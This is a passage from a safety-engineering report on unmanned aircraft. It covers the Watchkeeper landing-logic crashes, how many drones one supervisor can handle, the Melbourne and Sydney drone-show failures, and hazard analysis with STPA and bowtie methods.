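| 15:49:46.0 | 362 ft | Received altimeter readings of 0.34 and 0.94 metres and opened the window |
| 15:49:47.2 | Descending | Registered a touch, then a bounce |
| 15:49:48.8 | Descending | Reached the time limit, but master override blocked the abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 ft | Recorded the aircraft as on the ground |
| 15:50:25.5 | 136 ft | Found the altimeters unreliable and stopped using them |
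| 15:50:46.3 | 23 ft | Began the flare, then went straight to the steps for after a landing |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 ft | Impact, with the nose 35 degrees down |

An ordinary manoeuvre caused the supposed touch. The aircraft was above its planned glide path at the connect point, so it lowered its nose at up to 12 degrees a second to join the path. For the next 57 seconds it flew a steady approach while its software listed it as on the ground. The record had no visible effect because the software did not use it again until the flare, the point just above the runway where the aircraft makes its descent shallower. There, instead of levelling off, it moved its tail surfaces to push the nose down. It hit the runway about 100 metres short of the planned touchdown point. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

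Throughout, there was good evidence in the software's own data that its "on the ground" status was wrong. Its separate height value was accurate to within a metre at the flare, but the landing rule did not compare that value with the status. At 136 feet the software rejected both altimeters as unreliable, yet it kept the status it had derived from them 36 seconds earlier. Software that stores only "on the ground", without the readings behind it, cannot withdraw that status when the readings turn out to be false.

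This time the crew correctly believed that the aircraft was on its final approach. They were wrong about the software, which acted last, as it had in 2014. They expected it to complete a normal landing once nothing could make the aircraft turn away.

### Why the crew overrode the aborts

The inquiry named three causes: the use of laser height at the connect point, the cloud there, and the flawed landing logic. It listed selecting master override among 11 contributory factors and called it premature. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five, so the crew could have kept it in the air while they asked for advice or waited for better weather.

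Still, the crew had reasons to distrust the aborts. On both earlier approaches, the aircraft was close enough to its planned path to continue, but it aborted because it had not completed a landing, even though it had not yet started one. Both aborts were false alarms, but the second also cleared a false touchdown record from the aircraft's memory. When the crew suppressed the abort on the third approach, the aircraft continued with a false record still in memory. A manual abort at any time in those 57 seconds would have cleared it, but the crew had no sign that they needed one.

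Watchkeeper's manual lists 21 causes of an aborted landing and provides specific overrides for 12 of them. A timeout in the touchdown window is among the other nine, so only the broader master override could suppress it. The specific overrides for ground proximity and altitude deviation were swapped in the system, which the manual lists as a known problem.

The manual also described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, and the document that authorized the Army to fly it set no limits on cloud or visibility for landing. The procedure for landing in low cloud, printed on the crew's reference cards, was to select the altitude deviation override, which suppressed the ground proximity warnings that cloud tended to cause. The crew had briefed this procedure before take-off and treated it as routine. All this guidance made sense if cloud only triggered unnecessary warnings, but none of it covered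 the possibility that cloud could also make the aircraft register a landing.

Waiting for better weather might not have helped either, because the forecast issued around take-off gave little chance of improvement that day. Without master override, cloud at the connect point would probably have caused another abort. Asking for advice was the better option, but only if the crew could reach someone who knew the landing logic in detail.

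### A system that few people understood

In comments published with the inquiry, the director general of the Defence Safety Authority called the landing logic and flight control system extremely complex. Even with help from the companies involved, the investigators never understood them well enough to say whether other conditions could produce a false touchdown. This was partly because the full specification belonged to Elbit Systems, which supplied the aircraft, and investigators could read it only under supervision. They recommended that the Ministry of Defence obtain a complete description of the logic and have someone identify every circumstance in which the aircraft could register a landing in flight.

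After investigators of the first crash raised the problem with this software, the Military Aviation Authority issued formal safety advice to the ministry in February 2015, before the second crash. The ministry's project team classed the problem as one of capability, not safety, reasoning that an aircraft that failed this way would probably crash on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone. The team also thought the weather of October 2014 was unlikely to recur.

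The team was right about the runway. Its second argument failed because it considered only the chance of the same weather recurring, rather than the chance of a false touchdown from any cause. A gust had satisfied the rule in 2014, and a routine descent through fog satisfied it in 2015.

Thales UK suggested several changes, including a physical sensor on the wheels and different touchdown logic under master override. None was simple, and the work stalled while the project team waited for the first inquiry to report and Thales waited for instructions from the project team. Each had a reason to leave the next step to someone else, as the blast furnace and the transport department did at the steelworks. The report on the first crash came out in August 2016, nine months after the second crash.

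The Army's operators at Boscombe Down and the ministry's airworthiness authority were also unaware that, since 2013, Thales had restricted its own flights at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point. The restriction was unrelated to the landing logic, but following it would have kept the aircraft on the ground or in clearer air on 2 November.

Two more Watchkeepers crashed in early 2017. The Defence Safety Authority (2019) investigated the first, which was lost north of West Wales Airport on 3 February. The second crashed on 24 March, and the inquiry reported in the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) was instructed to look for significant similarities with the 2014 and 2015 crashes. Janes reports that the two inquiries found shortcomings in the flight-control system and in the drone's ability to operate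 in cold weather, so the problems extended beyond the touchdown rule.

Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former director general of the Defence Safety Authority, criticized Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". According to Janes, he also said they had given its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity" and had used too little simulation and data.

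The third approach at Boscombe Down supports the complaint about complexity. To foresee the crash, the crew would have had to know that the altimeters switched on far above their useful range, that the software accepted cloud as ground, that lowering the nose could count as a touchdown, and that an abort erased the result. The director general also found serious weaknesses in the unit's training, supervision and record-keeping, which the Army could correct by itself. But practice with the existing manuals would not have taught a crew those four facts, because the manuals did not contain them.

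### Wrong, strong and silent

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Sidney Dekker and David Woods, 2024) discusses how machines with high autonomy and high authority misbehave. Such a machine is wrong when it acts on a mistaken picture of its situation, strong when it can act without a person's agreement, and silent when it gives people little indication of what it is doing or why. The argument extends Woods and Sarter's earlier work on automation surprises.

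Both landing crashes fit the first term. The software recorded a landing in flight and acted on it.

The second term fits less well, because much of the software's strength came from the crew. At Boscombe Down, the software twice aborted the landing and flew away from the runway when left to itself. Master override removed its ability to abort but not its ability to push the nose down. The crew thought they were asserting their authority over a machine that was too cautious, but in practice they switched off the part of the software that had been restraining the landing sequence.

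At West Wales Airport, the software sent the crew a clear message that was false. At Boscombe Down, it displayed "Land Status Timeout" on all three approaches and, on the last two, briefly showed "Air Jump", its term for a bounce. These messages accurately described the software's state. An aircraft can bounce only after touching something, so "Air Jump" at over 300 feet was direct evidence that the software had wrongly registered a touchdown. The message first appeared nearly eight minutes before the crash, but a crew could infer this only if they knew how the landing sequence worked and had time to think about it.

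The helicopter at Ballina fits all three terms more closely. Its home position was wrong, it did not respond to the joystick while flying there, and nothing earlier in the flight had revealed the mistake. With Watchkeeper, a display that put two of the software's own values side by side, "on the ground" and "325 feet", would have shown the contradiction to a crew that knew nothing about the touchdown rule, and left them almost a minute to order an abort. More messages like the existing ones would not have solved the problem.

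## One person responsible for several aircraft

At Boscombe Down, a crew of three was supervising one aircraft, and for almost a minute none of them knew that its software had recorded a landing. Delivery companies and drone-show operators want one person to supervise ten aircraft or several hundred. That person's beliefs can diverge from those of each aircraft separately, and they have much less time to notice each divergence.

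### How knowledge ages between checks

Suppose a supervisor has ten inspection drones in the air. She looks at each in turn for 12 seconds, long enough to read its mode, position, height and battery charge. A full round takes 120 seconds, so each drone goes unwatched for 108 seconds at a time. Each additional drone adds 12 seconds to that gap.

| Aircraft | Full round | Each one unwatched for | Distance flown in that time at 12 m/s |
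|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 s | 36 s | 430 m |
| 10 | 120 s | 108 s | 1.3 km |
| 100 | 20 min | 19 min 48 s | 14 km |

If one of the ten drones develops a problem at a random moment, an average of about 49 seconds passes before she looks at it. The drone that was flying level towards rising ground had only 50 seconds before it would crash. If that happened to one of her ten, she would miss the problem whenever it began in the first 58 seconds after she looked away, because the drone would crash before she looked at it again. The chance of that is 58 in 120, or 48 percent. Even looking in time would help only if she read the mode as well as the map.

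A supervisor responsible for ten drones watches one at a time and relies on her memory of the other nine. An alarm can prompt her to check a drone sooner, but only if a designer anticipated the condition and a sensor detects it. A drone in the wrong mode may not trigger an alarm.

### One event, many interventions

A supervisor with a low average workload can still be overloaded when several drones need her at once. If she has ten drones and each needs a 20-second intervention three times an hour, they take up 600 seconds an hour, a sixth of her time. But if a helicopter enters the valley where they are flying, four of them may have to descend within 50 seconds. Handling them one at a time, she finishes the first two at 20 and 40 seconds. The third takes until 60 seconds and the fourth until 80, so both miss the deadline, and nobody is watching the other six in the meantime.

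One command to the whole fleet would be quicker, but an order that is right for most of the aircraft may send one of them into a hillside. A pilot in Melbourne faced a choice of this kind on 14 July 2023, after launching 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* reports that the drones had a wind limit of 15.6 knots. Readings on the ground before the launch were 12 to 14 knots, but the wind in the show area was more than twice the limit. The ground control station displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot did not know this, and the software had no alert for wind above the limit.

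Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 had errors showing they were out of position, and 78 more followed in the next half minute. The swarm still set off for the show area, as programmed. When more than half the drones had errors, the pilot sent a command to hold position but had not selected any aircraft to receive it. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected. By then 93 seconds had passed since the launch command, which, divided equally, would have given each drone less than a fifth of a second of the pilot's attention.

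The procedures suited faults that come one at a time. If a drone reported an autopilot failure, the pilot was supposed to send it back to the launch point. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at once, and that evening there were up to ten. The station could order the whole swarm home, but this would probably have caused many collisions, because the drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart during a show and had no sensors to avoid each other. Ordering them to land would have put them in the harbour. The safest general command was to hold position, but the wind was too strong for the drones to do so.

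The station then lost its connection to almost 400 drones within 20 seconds. Some were holding, some were trying to return and others were landing where they were. Of the drones still connected, seven were continuing the show. In all, 427 drones ended up in the water. The copilot took control of one runaway drone and shut it down on the pilot's order, which occupied half of the two-person flight crew with a single aircraft.

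The operator now has two approved pilots at every show, sends up single drones to test the wind, and requires the crew to decide at set points in the launch sequence whether to continue. A second pilot would have raised the attention available for each drone to two fifths of a second. The test flights and decision points probably matter more, because they let the crew stop while most or all of the drones are still on the ground.

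### What the capacity figures assume

Estimates from 2007 put the limit at four or five vehicles for a person who controls them directly, and about 12 for a person who supervises them. A simple calculation shows why such figures differ so much:

Aircraft per supervisor = (time each can safely be left ÷ time each check takes) + 1

For the ten inspection drones, this is 108 ÷ 12 + 1 = 10. If the supervisor needs 27 seconds to study a photograph at each check, the number falls to 108 ÷ 27 + 1 = 5. If the software can look after each aircraft for 20 minutes, a supervisor making 12-second checks can handle 101 aircraft. Capacity therefore depends heavily on how long the aircraft can manage alone, and the calculated figure holds only while nothing unexpected happens.

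The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a project called A26 to find out what one person can supervise. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), by Adams, Uriarte and colleagues, reviewed about 100 earlier papers. The experiments in those papers used groups of two to twenty vehicles, mostly in simulation, and none flew real aircraft on the kinds of missions companies now plan. Very few counted collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations. Most relied on participants' ratings of their own workload or trust, and the participants generally had no piloting experience.

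The team then built computer models of two jobs. In one, a supervisor in a control room watches up to 100 identical delivery drones en route, each making a separate delivery. In the other, a supervisor in difficult terrain directs up to 11 drones of different types. Some drop small spheres that start fires along a ridgeline, and others keep watch. The team had also planned to test people in a simulation but dropped this in 2021, partly because no suitable system was available.

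The models' results depend heavily on how workload grows with the number of aircraft. The team's modelling software, IMPRINT Pro from the Army Research Laboratory, adds the same workload for every extra aircraft. The researchers thought this unrealistic but found no adequate data for more than 10 to 15 vehicles, so they chose a logarithmic curve based on the time people take to search a visual scene. On this curve, going from 50 aircraft to 100 adds the same workload as going from five to ten. The assumption may be right, but it is built into the model, and it makes large fleets look more manageable.

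In 8,875 simulated shifts without incidents, workload depended most reliably on the number of drones and on how many took off together. The length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference, and most effects were small or negligible. The fire-starting job was much harder, and the model often showed the supervisor overloaded with only four drones, although Adams and colleagues suspect from field experience that it overestimates workload.

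The figure of 100 delivery drones was thus a setting in the model. Nobody in the study supervised 100 drones, or even one.

A further 11,700 runs added an unexpected event: a lost link, a mid-air collision or an emergency in the airspace. In the best case, the supervisor passed the affected drones to a specialist who handles such events for a much larger region, and workload rose only a little. The airspace emergency generally reduced workload, because grounding drones or passing them on left fewer to watch. The researchers also built in a 10 percent reduction in workload when the supervisor's mind wandered, so a low workload score can mean either that the job is easy or that the supervisor isn't paying attention.

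The delivery companies' experts expected each drone to have an unexpected event about once a week and to deal with most of them itself. At that rate, 100 drones would have about 14 events a day, and 7,000 would have about 1,000. One supervisor could perhaps cope with 14 if they came separately. The model left out simultaneous events, events that lead to others, the frequent radio dropouts that buildings cause, the specialist's own workload, and the details of each handover. A storm over a city could leave the specialist responsible for dozens of drones within a minute, and the specialist would know less about each one than the person who had been watching it.

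Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can manage more aircraft if the aircraft respond properly to unexpected events by themselves. The main question is therefore whether the software is reliable, which was assumed in the models.

Software for coordinating large groups has since advanced. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft while a human sets the limits and can override it. This shows how many aircraft the software can direct, but not how many a person could usefully override.

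### What the rules require

Section 107.35 of the US federal rules for small drones (Part 107) prohibits one person from operating several aircraft at once. The pilot or a network of observers must also keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA can waive these limits. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, reports that the agency already does so case by case for small drones flown in groups. Even when the one-aircraft limit is waived, the remote pilot in command is still responsible for all the aircraft.

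In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for low-altitude flights beyond the pilot's sight, such as package delivery and infrastructure inspection. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the proposal as a shift away from a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. According to AirData, which sells drone software, Part 107 is for individual remote pilots and Part 108 is for organizations. The proposed operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety of a company's flights, which is a different job from monitoring several drones at once.

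Part 108 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), and Ryan found it still under review on 3 December. The government has not published the final text, which may define responsibilities differently from the proposal.

International standards address one part of the problem. ICAO's definition of a lost link, in force since November, covers a pilot who is trying to act, but not one who has a perfect link to an aircraft and will not look at it for another 108 seconds.

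### Accountability without authority

Neogi and colleagues use the term "authority–responsibility mismatch" for cases like this pilot's, where one agent is authorized to carry out an activity and a different agent is responsible for its outcome. The responsible agent then has to monitor the other, so each aircraft that flies itself under a human's responsibility gives that human another monitoring task.

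Neogi and colleagues describe a simulation that shows how this monitoring can fail. Amy Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University modelled a day's work for a small drone delivery service, with five vehicles making 60 flights. One vehicle had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight. None of the several forms of monitoring the group tried detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy varied with which team members had the relevant information and when they checked.

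When the simulated team became busy, it postponed its checks until they were too late to help. Neogi and colleagues note that delaying ordinary work has immediate consequences, while a missed check usually goes unnoticed if nothing is wrong. A busy supervisor therefore tends to drop the checks first. Airlines address this by explicitly requiring crews to monitor, and the researchers suggest that drone operations may need a similar rule. They also dispute the common view that people are simply bad at monitoring. The 1951 report usually cited for that view says that people are poor *passive* monitors, so better tools and tasks may improve their performance.

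There is still a good case for keeping one human accountable. Designers cannot anticipate everything, and for now it is mainly people who recover the situation when something unforeseen happens. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of those incidents, and more than 45 percent of the malfunctions had no checklist or procedure. Having one accountable person also reduces the risk of an authority gap between organizations, like the one that left Watchkeeper's landing logic unrepaired. That person also has a strong reason to refuse to launch a flight, because they will have to answer for it.

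But making a person accountable does not give that person the means to act. Neogi and colleagues expect some proposed designs to severely limit a pilot's ability to intervene, compared with flying today. A pilot who lacks enough awareness of the situation, enough time or enough skill may be unable to step in. It is unclear what a pilot could do if the system controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft failed catastrophically. Giving machines every task they are good at can also leave the human without the awareness needed to take over, which the researchers think sets the human up to fail.

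The incident figures are weaker evidence for fleets than for airliners. Each crew in that review had one aircraft to save and gave it their full attention. A supervisor with ten drones may be just as able to invent a way to save any one of them, but still lose several because there is no time to do it for all ten.

The argument for holding one person accountable is strongest before take-off, when that person can keep the whole fleet on the ground. The pilot in Melbourne had that power and used it badly, while probably under pressure to go ahead and constantly interrupted by the client and others. Two minutes later, the pilot was still responsible for the fleet but had very little control over it. It would be fairer, and probably safer, to hold the pilot accountable for the decisions a pilot can make, and the company and the designers accountable for what the aircraft do in the seconds when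 no human could respond.

### Sydney, May 2026

On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were performing over Cockle Bay in Sydney for the Vivid Sydney festival. Their double helix formation began to lose its shape, and 89 drones came down. According to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026), 83 fell into the water and six onto a boardwalk. Nobody reported an injury.

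SkyMagic, the company running the show, said in SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* that an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" had made some drones' positions less accurate, and that those drones then started their failsafe landing procedures. Any that ran into the geofence, a virtual boundary around the flying area, shut down and fell into the water. The drones followed rules that people had written beforehand, and nobody had to approve each case. A pilot who spent 12 seconds on each of the 89 drones would have needed nearly 18 minutes.

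The operators could still end the performance, and the festival says they did so after identifying a technical issue. This mattered for the roughly 900 drones that had not fallen, but the operators could do nothing for a drone that had already shut down in the air. Overriding the landing procedure might also have made things worse, because a drone that cannot reliably determine its position is a danger to its neighbours in a tight formation.

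Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, write that with autonomous aircraft, responsibility for handling an emergency shifts from the pilot to the aircraft. The aircraft does take over choosing where to land and getting there, but it cannot be held accountable for the result. In Sydney, SkyMagic and its pilots remained accountable, although software controlled what those 89 drones did.

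SkyMagic says that no drone left the show's safety boundary and that both the system and the crew responded appropriately. *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* (Nelson, 2026) quotes a witness who thought the drones were well outside their flying zone and saw them fall within metres of people. The drones could have stayed inside the boundary and still fallen that close if spectators were standing near its edge. In that case, whoever drew the boundary had more influence over how close the drones came to people than anyone at the controls that night.

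This explanation of the cause comes from SkyMagic itself. The ATSB (2026) lists the accident under data-link problems as well as collisions, and expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of the year. If SkyMagic's explanation is correct, the pilots in Sydney had less chance than the pilot in Melbourne to prevent the accident by refusing to launch. In Melbourne, the ground station showed the excessive wind soon after take-off, and a test flight at show height could have revealed it earlier. SkyMagic says the Sydney problem had not appeared in testing, rehearsal or the checks immediately before take-off.

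## Finding the hazard with system-theoretic process analysis

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, works from a description of the system. Analysts start with the outcomes they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could cause them, so they can begin before anyone has built an aircraft. Rehearsals and pre-flight checks catch only the problems that occur during them. Simulation has a similar limit, as Johnson and colleagues point out, because it covers what its designers set out to test and often assumes that the automation is reliable.

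### The four steps

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides the method into four steps. The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as an injury, a wrecked aircraft or a test flight that collects no data. They next list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. An aircraft flying too close to another is a hazard, but a thunderstorm is part of the surroundings because no designer can prevent it. They then turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.

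The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that places controllers with more authority above those with less. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. Each controller's box lists its responsibilities and its process model. The diagram can leave out equipment that only relays messages.

The analysts then search the commands in the diagram for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A controller can fail to give a needed command or give an unsafe one. It can give a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It can also stop a command too soon or apply it for too long. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner list five elements of a well-written unsafe control action: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the command, the context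 and the resulting hazard.

The context is essential, because a command that was always unsafe would not belong in the design. In an example from Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024), a lander's computer disables the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air, much as the Mars Polar Lander's did. The same command would be correct just after touchdown.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a correct command could fail to take effect. In Thomas's example, vibration from the unfolding legs causes a false touchdown signal, so the computer's process model changes to "on the ground". In the power line case, the radio dropped a correct command. For each scenario, the analysts propose a requirement that would prevent it or limit the harm.

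### An operator who approves plans

Johnson and colleagues applied these steps to their abstract system, in which one operator supervises several aircraft through a fleet controller. They listed three losses: failure of the mission, death or permanent disabling injury, and loss of or damage to aircraft or equipment. Their example hazards are aircraft that do not complete their tasks, aircraft that suffer structural damage, and aircraft that fly too close together or too far apart.

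In the control structure, the operator is above the fleet controller, which draws up the plans, and the fleet controller is above the aircraft's flight controllers. The published example is about the operator's command to approve a plan.

The approve command can be unsafe in three ways. The operator may withhold approval from a plan that would achieve the aims, approve a plan that would not, or approve a good plan so late that it no longer works. A fourth type of unsafe command, wrong duration, does not apply because approval is a single event.

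Johnson and colleagues published three scenarios for late approval. In one, a request that was not urgent when it reached the operator becomes urgent as the mission changes, and the system has no alert for this. In another, the fleet controller revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking one version before the next arrives. In the third, a plan stops suiting the mission between approval and execution. This can happen because the system lets operators approve plans far in advance, interference delays the command, or the operator cannot change a plan after approving it. The plan may also have been infeasible from the start, or the system may be unable to detect changes that invalidate an approved plan.

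Suppose the operator approves a plan at 2:00 for one aircraft to cross a valley at 2:20. At 2:10 a rescue helicopter starts work in the valley. The operator sees the helicopter on a traffic display but assumes that the fleet controller checks approved plans against new traffic. The fleet controller checks traffic only when it draws up a plan, so the aircraft enters the valley at 2:20. Every message arrived, and the fleet controller's software did what its specification required. The operator's beliefs about which plan is in force and who is flying match the software's records, but the operator wrongly believes that the fleet controller is still checking whether the plan is safe.

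Johnson and colleagues ask designers which controller must make sure a command is still appropriate if time passes between its approval and its execution.

They list this scenario under late approval, but the operator in the valley approved the plan promptly, so it fits better as a correct command that later became unsafe. The label matters little as long as the scenario leads to the right requirement. McCafferty and Bumgardner had similar trouble sorting entries, and concluded that recording the problem mattered more than choosing its category, unless the category would change the remedy.

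The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions. The recommendations include alerting the operator when a task becomes urgent and preventing constant replanning from shutting the operator out. The analysis raised so many questions because it was done early. An abstract model can show that an approved plan needs continued checking, but not whether a person or a program would do this better.

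### A worked example: "take manual control"

A hypothetical drone can illustrate the whole method on a smaller scale. The drone maps farmland, following a stored route at 15 metres a second while one supervisor watches. If she presses a button marked "manual", the aircraft responds to her control sticks, and when the sticks are centred it flies straight and level. If they stay centred for 20 seconds, the software returns the aircraft to its route. The designers added this rule in case a supervisor has to leave her seat.

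**Loss (L-1):** the death or injury of a person.

**Hazard (H-1):** in flight, the aircraft is less than 50 metres from a hillside, a structure or another aircraft.

A drone that hits a radio mast injures nobody if the field below is empty, but STPA considers worst-case surroundings, so the analyst assumes someone is in the field.

The control structure has three levels. The supervisor sends the autopilot stick movements and two commands, "take manual control" and "return to route". She receives the aircraft's mode, position and height, and a camera picture. The autopilot moves the control surfaces and sets the motor's power, and it receives sensor readings from the airframe. The supervisor and the autopilot each have a belief about who is flying.

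| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor does not take manual control when the route leads within 50 metres of a mast that is missing from the aircraft's map [H-1] |
| Given | The supervisor takes manual control with the sticks centred when the autopilot is climbing to clear a hill [H-1] |
| Too late | The supervisor takes manual control too late when the aircraft is heading for a mast and is already less than 160 metres from it [H-1] |
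| Wrong order | The supervisor takes manual control before opening her throttle when the aircraft is low over rising ground [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because the command is a single press |

The 160 metres is the sum of the 50 metres the aircraft must keep from the mast, the 80 metres it needs to turn away, and the 30 metres it covers in the two seconds between the press and the start of the turn.

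Staying in manual too long can still be dangerous, but the analyst would record that under "return to route", as a command not given or given too late. If the supervisor had to hold down a switch to keep control, wrong duration would also apply here, because she might let go too soon.

In **Scenario 1**, an authority overlap leads to the late command. The supervisor takes manual control to look at a flooded field, then lets the sticks centre while she studies the picture. After 20 seconds the software returns to the route, which leads straight ahead here, so the aircraft's movement does not change. Later the route bends towards the mast. At 200 metres from the mast she moves the stick, but the aircraft does not respond. She takes four seconds to realize that she is no longer flying and press the button. By then the aircraft is 140 metres from the mast, which is too close.

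**Requirement 1:** at least five seconds before the software ends manual control, the station must sound a warning that it uses for nothing else.

**Scenario 2, for the command given during a climb.** The supervisor leans across the console to speak to a colleague and presses the button without noticing. The aircraft has been climbing to clear a hill, but it levels off because her sticks are centred. She thinks the software is flying, while the software registers her as flying, which makes this an authority gap. The 20-second rule would return the aircraft to its route, but the aircraft will reach the hillside in 12 seconds.

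**Requirement 2:** the autopilot must keep flying the route until the supervisor confirms that she wants manual control.

No component fails in either scenario. The designers added the 20-second rule to prevent a gap, but it causes the overlap in scenario 1 and acts too slowly to close the gap in scenario 2.

Johnson and colleagues require analysts to re-examine the system after each change, and Requirement 2 shows why. Suppose the designers treat a stick movement as confirmation. The autopilot is turning towards a mast, and the supervisor presses the button to stop the turn. She wants to fly straight, so she leaves the sticks centred. The software receives no confirmation and continues the turn, but she believes she has stopped it. Using a second press as confirmation would avoid this, but if it takes another second, the aircraft travels 15 metres further, and the limit in the "too late"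 entry rises from 160 to 175 metres.

### A trial on a scale-model airliner

McCafferty and Bumgardner tried STPA at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre on a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. They wanted to compare STPA with test hazard analysis, the conventional method in flight testing. That method ends with the effects of a hazard, whereas STPA begins with the losses. Their team examined 33 commands and identified 73 unsafe control actions.

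Several entries concern who is flying the aircraft. In one, the automatic control fails and hands the aircraft back to the operator, who doesn't realize this and so gives no stick input. An indicator showed that the automatic system was healthy and should be able to take control, but not whether it had control. The team proposed sounding a tone when the mode changes and asked a second crew member to monitor the mode.

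In another entry, someone changing seats knocks the autopilot switch when the operator is not ready to fly. In a related one, the throttle moves unnoticed while the software is flying, so the setting is wrong when the operator takes over. Tomas would have had this problem with his closed throttle, and the displays had no throttle position indicator to reveal it. The team's remedy for both was to ban seat changes in flight.

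Drawing the control structure also exposed mistakes in the team's understanding of the aircraft. They had assumed that a "Datalink Management Unit" was a controller, but it was an Ethernet switch. When they disagreed about whether a roll command moved the flaps, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the code contained such a command but that it was disabled.

McCafferty and Bumgardner concluded that STPA took significantly more time than test hazard analysis but was likely to identify more risks and lead to more comprehensive remedies. They found specific hardware and software failures harder to identify with STPA. They based this comparison on judgement and did not have two teams analyse the same aircraft and count what each found, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from STPA and how much from spending longer on the problem with the engineers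 in the room.

They also left out scenarios in which a correct command fails to take effect, and dropped entries that depended on several failures at once. One dropped entry required a faulty handover to the autopilot, poor communication and an operator with no hands on the controls. Because the design was already fixed, most of their remedies were procedures.

That rule keeps the list manageable, but accidents often involve such combinations, as at Nogales. A single entry would still have covered the central danger there, which was that the pilot would take control at the second console while its lever was in the stop position. The rule is reasonable for writing entries, as long as the analysts consider combinations again when they write scenarios.

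### The aviation authorities' evaluation

In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report on a larger evaluation with about 20 experts from the FAA and others from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, ICAO and NASA. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed the standard safety assessments. Before they were told what problems those systems had had in service, they identified real flaws that teams using the standard methods had overlooked.

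In the closing survey, more than two thirds of those who answered each question agreed. All participants thought STPA was better at identifying and documenting assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would have been more reliable than current practice at catching the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019.

Opinions given at the end of a course are weak evidence, and the people running the evaluation were not neutral. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors. The participants spoke for themselves rather than their agencies and did not apply the method to a full certification project.

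An engine control system for large aircraft provides stronger evidence. It had passed the standard assessments and two years of flight testing when analysts applied STPA to it. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the analysts found a potentially catastrophic failure with a single common cause, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and that the findings led to late design changes. Regulators later approved similar systems on other aircraft without STPA. One of those systems twice shut down both engines in the way the STPA analysis had predicted. The changes made after the second event matched those the STPA analysts had proposed years before.

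These predictions came before the events, so they cannot be hindsight. But the case appears in a list of the method's successes. To judge how well STPA predicts accidents, we would also need to know how many of its other warnings were not followed by an accident, and which accidents it missed.

The evaluation and the Dutch trial give different impressions of how hard the method is to learn. McCafferty and Bumgardner felt comfortable applying it after 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials. Thomas and Van Houdt say a team typically needs an expert facilitator, usually someone with years of experience, and has limited success without one. Both may be right, since a beginner can fill in the tables without knowing what is missing.

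### Nine experts and a bowtie

A bowtie analysis puts a hazard in the middle, its causes on one side and its outcomes on the other, then adds measures that could block each path. In *Bowtie Analysis of the Effects of Unmanned Aircraft on Air Traffic Control*, Edwards, Wolter and colleagues used this method at NASA to study remotely piloted cargo aircraft in ordinary airspace. They drafted the analysis from documents and discussions with colleagues. In August 2020, six air traffic controllers, two remote pilots and an airline pilot spent 27 hours over five days correcting and extending it.

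The group examined five areas of risk: delays in communication and manoeuvring, loss of the radio link, encounters with aircraft flying by sight, systems for detecting and avoiding traffic, and operations around airports. The remote pilots insisted on distinguishing a partial loss of the link from a total one. They worried most about losing the aircraft's reports while commands still got through. The group recommended an alert for this case and a procedure for cutting the link completely.

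The group also found that a lost-link route can become unsuitable after take-off, for instance when a storm or another aircraft's emergency is in the way. The approved plan in Johnson and colleagues' analysis had the same problem. The remote pilots said that military crews update the route during flight, but the group noted that a pilot could enter the change incorrectly.

In *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, a thesis on the same multi-aircraft system, Johnson (2021) argues that none of the traditional techniques can provide recommendations early in a system's development. The bowtie study is evidence against this broad claim, because it produced many recommendations for a type of cargo service that was still being planned.

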